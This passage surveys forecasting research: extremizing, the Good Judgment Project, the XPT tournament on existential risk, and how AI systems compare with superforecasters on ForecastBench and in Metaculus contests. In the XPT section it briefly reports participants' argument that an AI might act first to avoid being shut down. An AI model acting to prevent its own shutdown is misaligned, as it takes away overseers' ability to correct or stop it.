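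Weighting forecasters by skill helps modestly. In the later tournament, Himmelstein and colleagues found that weights based on past accuracy lowered the crowd's Brier score from 0.271 to 0.238 among volunteers, and from 0.339 to 0.324 among paid workers. More sophisticated measures of skill added little.

Extremizing can change a forecast much more. Suppose the weighted average is 70%, and *a* is 2. The log odds of 70% are about 0.85, doubling them gives about 1.69, and converting back gives about 84.5%. These are the Brier scores on the 0 to 2 scale:

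| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 84.5% | 0.05 | 1.43 |

Extremizing improves the score by 0.13 when the crowd favors the correct outcome and worsens it by 0.45 when it doesn't. It therefore helps overall only if the crowd's average is underconfident enough that such events happen more than about 77% of the time, which is halfway between the two forecasts.

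Although GJP's individual forecasters were slightly overconfident given what each of them knew, the average of many people's forecasts is underconfident given what they know collectively. Extremizing corrects the average's calibration without teaching the forecasters anything new.

### Why averages are too cautious, and when extremizing hurts

Jonathan Baron and other GJP researchers explained why averaged forecasts tend to be too moderate in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). One reason is that random errors can't go past the ends of the probability scale. Suppose the right answer is 95% and people's errors are equally likely to be 10 points up or down. Those who err downwards say 85%, but those who err upwards can only say 100%, so the average is 92.5%. This affects the plain average of probabilities, but not the median and arguably not the average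 of log odds, so it is a weak reason to extremize the kind of average GJP used.

The other reason applies to all three kinds of average. Each forecaster knows only part of the available information, so she sensibly stays closer to 50%. Suppose two people start from 50% and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Each piece favours the event by 7 to 3. Someone who had both would multiply the odds, getting 49 to 9, or about 84.5%. Any weighted average of the two forecasts is 70%, but extremizing that average with *a* = 2 also gives about 84.5%.

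Suppose instead that both people read the same newspaper article. They have one piece of evidence between them, so 70% is the right answer and extremizing makes the forecast worse. The right value of *a* therefore depends on how much information the forecasters share. The elite teams, whose members constantly swapped news, should need less extremizing than a crowd of strangers. According to Kokotajlo, GJP did adjust the amount to the group's diversity and sophistication.

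Extremizing away from 50% can also push a forecast in the wrong direction. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* describes a more precise version that moves the average away from the prior probability, the probability before anyone looked at the evidence. Suppose the prior is 10%, and two people find independent evidence that each justifies raising it to 30%. Together their evidence supports about 62%. The simple rule with *a* = 2 instead lowers the forecast to about 16%, because 30% is below 50%.

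The analyst has to choose *a*, usually by seeing what would have worked on past questions. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that this adds another number to tune. The post cites Satopää's finding that the best values for a set of geopolitical questions lay between 1.16 and 3.92, which would turn an average of 70% into 73% and 97% respectively. An expert Kokotajlo interviewed thought, based on more recent data, that extremizing's success in the tournament had been a fluke. Kokotajlo worried that extremizing would bring small gains most of the time and occasional big losses, as in the worked example.

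The full method was still very hard for any individual to beat. *Superforecasting* seems to credit only one person, Doug Lorch, with beating it in Year 2, when his Brier score was 0.14. Kokotajlo points out that the book's percentages for Lorch and GJP are hard to reconcile, so even that is uncertain.

### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts?

*The Secret Ingredients of Superforecasting*, from INSEAD Knowledge, presents the most famous claim about superforecasters, that they beat professional intelligence analysts by about 30% even though the analysts could see classified information. In a talk that Kokotajlo quotes, Tetlock made the narrower claim that GJP outperformed a prediction market inside the intelligence community by "25 or 30 percent". That comparison was with a market price, not with the analysts' individual judgments or the agencies' official assessments.

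Tetlock added that superforecasters were beating GJP's own prediction market, where the traders were volunteers without security clearances, by about the same margin. If so, the two markets were about equally accurate, and most of the gap looks like one between superforecasters and prediction markets in general. *Superforecasting* gives a similar figure, with superforecaster teams beating prediction markets by 15% to 30%.

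Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reached a compatible conclusion when they reviewed the claim and the study by Goldstein and colleagues that compared the two groups. They attribute part of the gap to how the forecasts were combined. GJP could weight its forecasters by their track records, discount stale forecasts and extremize the result, while a market price depends on who trades and how much they stake. GJP had also picked its superforecasters from thousands of people based on their scores. A fair test of the people would select analysts the same way, ask both groups for probabilities and combine the answers with the same formula.

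The near tie between the markets is perhaps the more surprising result, because it suggests that secret information gave the analysts little or no advantage over volunteers reading the news. The type of question may partly explain this, since journalists heavily cover publicly checkable events such as elections and resignations. Classified sources could help much more with a question such as whether a government is hiding a weapons programme.

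## From the book Superforecasting to forecasts about AI and by AI

Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) turned the tournament results into advice for general readers. The book argues that foresight is a measurable skill that depends largely on habits of thought other people can learn. Kokotajlo summarises the method it recommends. The forecaster breaks a hard question into parts she can estimate, starts from base rates (the "outside view"), and then adjusts for the details of the case (the "inside view"). She also looks for people who see the question differently and blends their estimates with her own.

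*Superforecasting* warns against accidentally answering an easier question than the one asked. For example, forecasters had to judge whether at least one test of Yasser Arafat's remains would detect polonium. They could easily have asked instead whether Israel would have been willing to kill him, which is easier to have an opinion about but doesn't settle what a laboratory will find.

The book also recommends many small updates and an occasional large one. The size of an update should depend on how much more likely the news is if the event will happen than if it won't. Suppose a forecaster gives a minister a 20% chance of resigning this year, or odds of 1:4. An ally then withdraws support, which the forecaster thinks is twice as likely if the minister will resign this year than if not. The odds double to 2:4, so the forecast should rise to about 33%.

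Some of the book's advice has better support than the rest. The book tells forecasters to distinguish as many degrees of doubt as the problem permits, and Kokotajlo cites a 2018 study by Friedman and colleagues in which superforecasters' scores got worse when the researchers rounded their forecasts. Kokotajlo first wrote that rounding to the nearest 5 points was enough to worsen the scores, then corrected the figure to 10. The book also urges constant practice with scoring. Kokotajlo lists 15 things associated with good forecasting in GJP's data and experience, in rough order of importance and confidence, and practice is last.

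Tetlock and Gardner see no evidence that anyone can forecast politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". They think such forecasts are so hard because small accidents can have large consequences. For long-range questions, Tetlock suggests finding shorter-term questions that can be checked and whose answers would change one's view of the distant one. This helps only if the shorter-term questions are informative about the distant one, which is hard to establish.

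### Uptake among effective altruists

Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Many of them worry about existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future, and need probabilities for events that have never happened. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's largest funders, released a free web app for practising calibration. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, funded a paper by Tetlock and colleagues, according to the Longterm Wiki.

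In 2019, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, published Kokotajlo's review of the GJP evidence. Kokotajlo warned that the evidence came mainly from geopolitical questions about events at most a few years ahead, and might not apply to technology. But if superforecasters' advantage did carry over, it could mean 300 days' warning of an important AI milestone instead of 100.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock conceded in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and it is hard to find short-run events that can stand in for the long-run outcome. Tetlock also co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which nevertheless tried to run a tournament on existential risk in the summer of 2022.

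### Superforecasters and experts on AI risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and its 172 questions covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and related subjects. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, describes four stages in which participants refined their forecasts and explained them to teammates.

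Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so FRI used "reciprocal scoring" for questions beyond 2030. Participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and scored well if they came close. FRI also offered prizes for good explanations.

The table gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. A catastrophe here means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

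| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons had a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by then, higher than AI's, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, much lower than AI's. Although the two groups disagreed about the risk from AI, both gave it the largest share when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks.

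Sceptical participants stressed logistics, arguing that millions of people live in remote places, that an AI would gain little from hunting them down, and that humans would defend themselves. More worried participants pointed to bioweapons, nuclear weapons and technologies that an AI might invent after improving itself, and argued that it might act first to avoid being shut down. Participants also disagreed about how soon advanced AI would arrive.

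Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive explains only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or had changed the economy just as profoundly. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. When FRI moved the deadline to 2200, the figures were 3% and 7%, much closer in relative terms. So the superforecasters may have doubted the speed of a disaster more than its possibility. This is tentative, because only 23 experts answered and the follow-up question did not specify AI as the cause.

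### Why so few people changed their minds

Neither side changed its views much after four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing faint clues about the future, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, with little risk of being embarrassed by the outcome. People who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

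Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gave more mundane reasons. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, forgetting the details in the meantime, and working with "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. A third said that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The XPT is therefore stronger evidence that this format failed to produce agreement than that the disagreement can't be resolved.

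The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People already worried about existential risk were probably more willing to spend months discussing it, though that doesn't make their forecasts wrong.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups on four AI benchmarks. The percentages are the probabilities each group had given to the actual result.

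| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, achieved in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more severely. But the four errors are closer to one mistake than to four independent ones, because all four results depended on how quickly language models improved.

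Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts had also expected faster progress in green technology, and their forecasts there were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

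Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but no such evidence that it beat the trend formula.

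FRI found that the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. It had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust, but these results gave it no basis for doing so.

### How much weight the low estimates deserve

The superforecasters have a public record of accuracy, which most AI experts lack. They may also be less prone to the groupthink of a specialist field. Knowing how to build an AI system doesn't make someone an expert on whether governments and armies could stop it, so part of the question is closer to the subjects superforecasters usually forecast.

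However, superforecasters' record comes mostly from questions that resolved within a year or two, where base rates are available and mistakes come to light quickly. A forecast of the risk that AI wipes out humanity will get no useful feedback for decades. It also depends heavily on the choice of reference class, because no past case closely resembles the arrival of a machine more capable than its makers. A forecaster who starts from how often technologies have wiped out humanity will get a very low probability, while one who starts from what happened to less capable species when humans arrived will get a higher one.

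The two groups' forecasts of extinction caused by AI by 2100 can be scored only if it doesn't happen, and even then their scores will barely differ. A forecast of 0.38% will have a Brier score of about 0.00001 on the 0 to 1 scale, and a forecast of 3% will have a score of 0.0009.

The numbers also depend on how people express them. One commenter on FRI's announcement cited a public survey in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An FRI employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the eightfold gap between the two groups.

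The forecasters with the best reciprocal scores gave lower risks, which seems to favour the superforecasters. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters outscored the experts only by being better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often talk to each other. The benchmark comparison, where the experts did better, is more direct evidence on AI. It gives reason to doubt that superforecasters' general record carries over to AI, though it doesn't show that the experts' figure for extinction is right.

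### AI systems against superforecasters

FRI also runs ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters and the public. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that the models forecast events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, so they can't have seen the answers in training. The benchmark's "market" questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and its software generates "dataset" questions from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict.

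*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) reports that in 2024 the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 on the 0 to 1 scale and the public had a score of about 0.121. The best models scored about 0.122 if they could see the crowd's forecast on market questions, and 0.136 if they could not. Someone who was always 89% confident and right 89% of the time would score about 0.096, and someone who was always 86% confident and right 86% of the time would score about 0.122.

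In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute contrasted two predictions of how long AI would need to match top human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

In July 2026 the Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argued that the best humans and AI systems were already statistically tied. The Forecasting Research Institute responded the same month with *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14 to 0.16). Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters'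 median on market questions.

Failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that there is none, and FRI describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. The human benchmark is demanding in one respect, because it is the median forecast of many superforecasters, which should be more accurate than a typical superforecaster's.

### The objection from Good Judgment Inc.

Warren Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, objected that the superforecasters' predictions were two years old and that the newer models had answered entirely different questions, which FRI had confirmed to him. Hatch wants both sides to forecast the same questions at the same time with the same information, and says that no leading AI company has accepted Good Judgment Inc.'s invitation to such a contest. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in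 the answer, but the objection is sound because, without shared questions, FRI has to estimate how well the 2024 superforecasters would have done on the 2026 questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, so the benchmark omits the teamwork that made GJP's elite groups so strong. It also questions how much independent judgment the models show. In an earlier FRI analysis, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Copying a good market is a sensible way to score well, but it gives no new information to someone who can already see the price.

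FRI has given only a partial answer so far. It acknowledges that its statistical extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. It appears not to have published any results from that round by early December.

### The Metaculus contests

The forecasting site Metaculus has run the kind of contest Hatch asks for, although with different people. It picks ten "Pros" for their records on the site and compares their combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. According to Metaculus, both sides answered the same 99 questions in spring 2026. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots forecast in the last 90 minutes without seeing the Pros' numbers. Metaculus chose the bot team by its results on other questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the shared ones.

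On a yes/no question that resolves "yes", the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability). Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The table uses results from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Its last column converts each average score into the probability the bots would have assigned to the correct answer if the Pros had assigned it 70%.

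| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 70% |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The Pros' summer lead of 0.26 points per question was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), though four individual Pros still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so selecting good forecasters mattered for bots as it had for GJP's volunteers.

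Hatch replies that Metaculus Pros are not Superforecasters, a name that Good Judgment Inc. has trademarked and reserves for people who pass its certification. Good Judgment's teams may be better than the Pros, but the trademark isn't evidence of that. *Not So Fast* had cited the Pros' large margins over AI as support, and those margins nearly disappeared in 2026. The contest's questions resolve within months, so the results may not apply to longer-range forecasts.

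In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) reversed a view from a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, now thinks judgment matters less than it seemed, because people often use it as a substitute for research they have no time to do. An AI system can do a week's worth of this research in half an hour, but it can still be overconfident, misapply probability or fail to open a web page.

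Developers now train models directly on forecasting outcomes. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated about 52,000 questions from news articles and rewarded a small model for correct answers and good Brier scores. The model's accuracy and calibration improved, and the calibration gains carried over to tests unrelated to forecasting. Rewarding accuracy alone made calibration worse.
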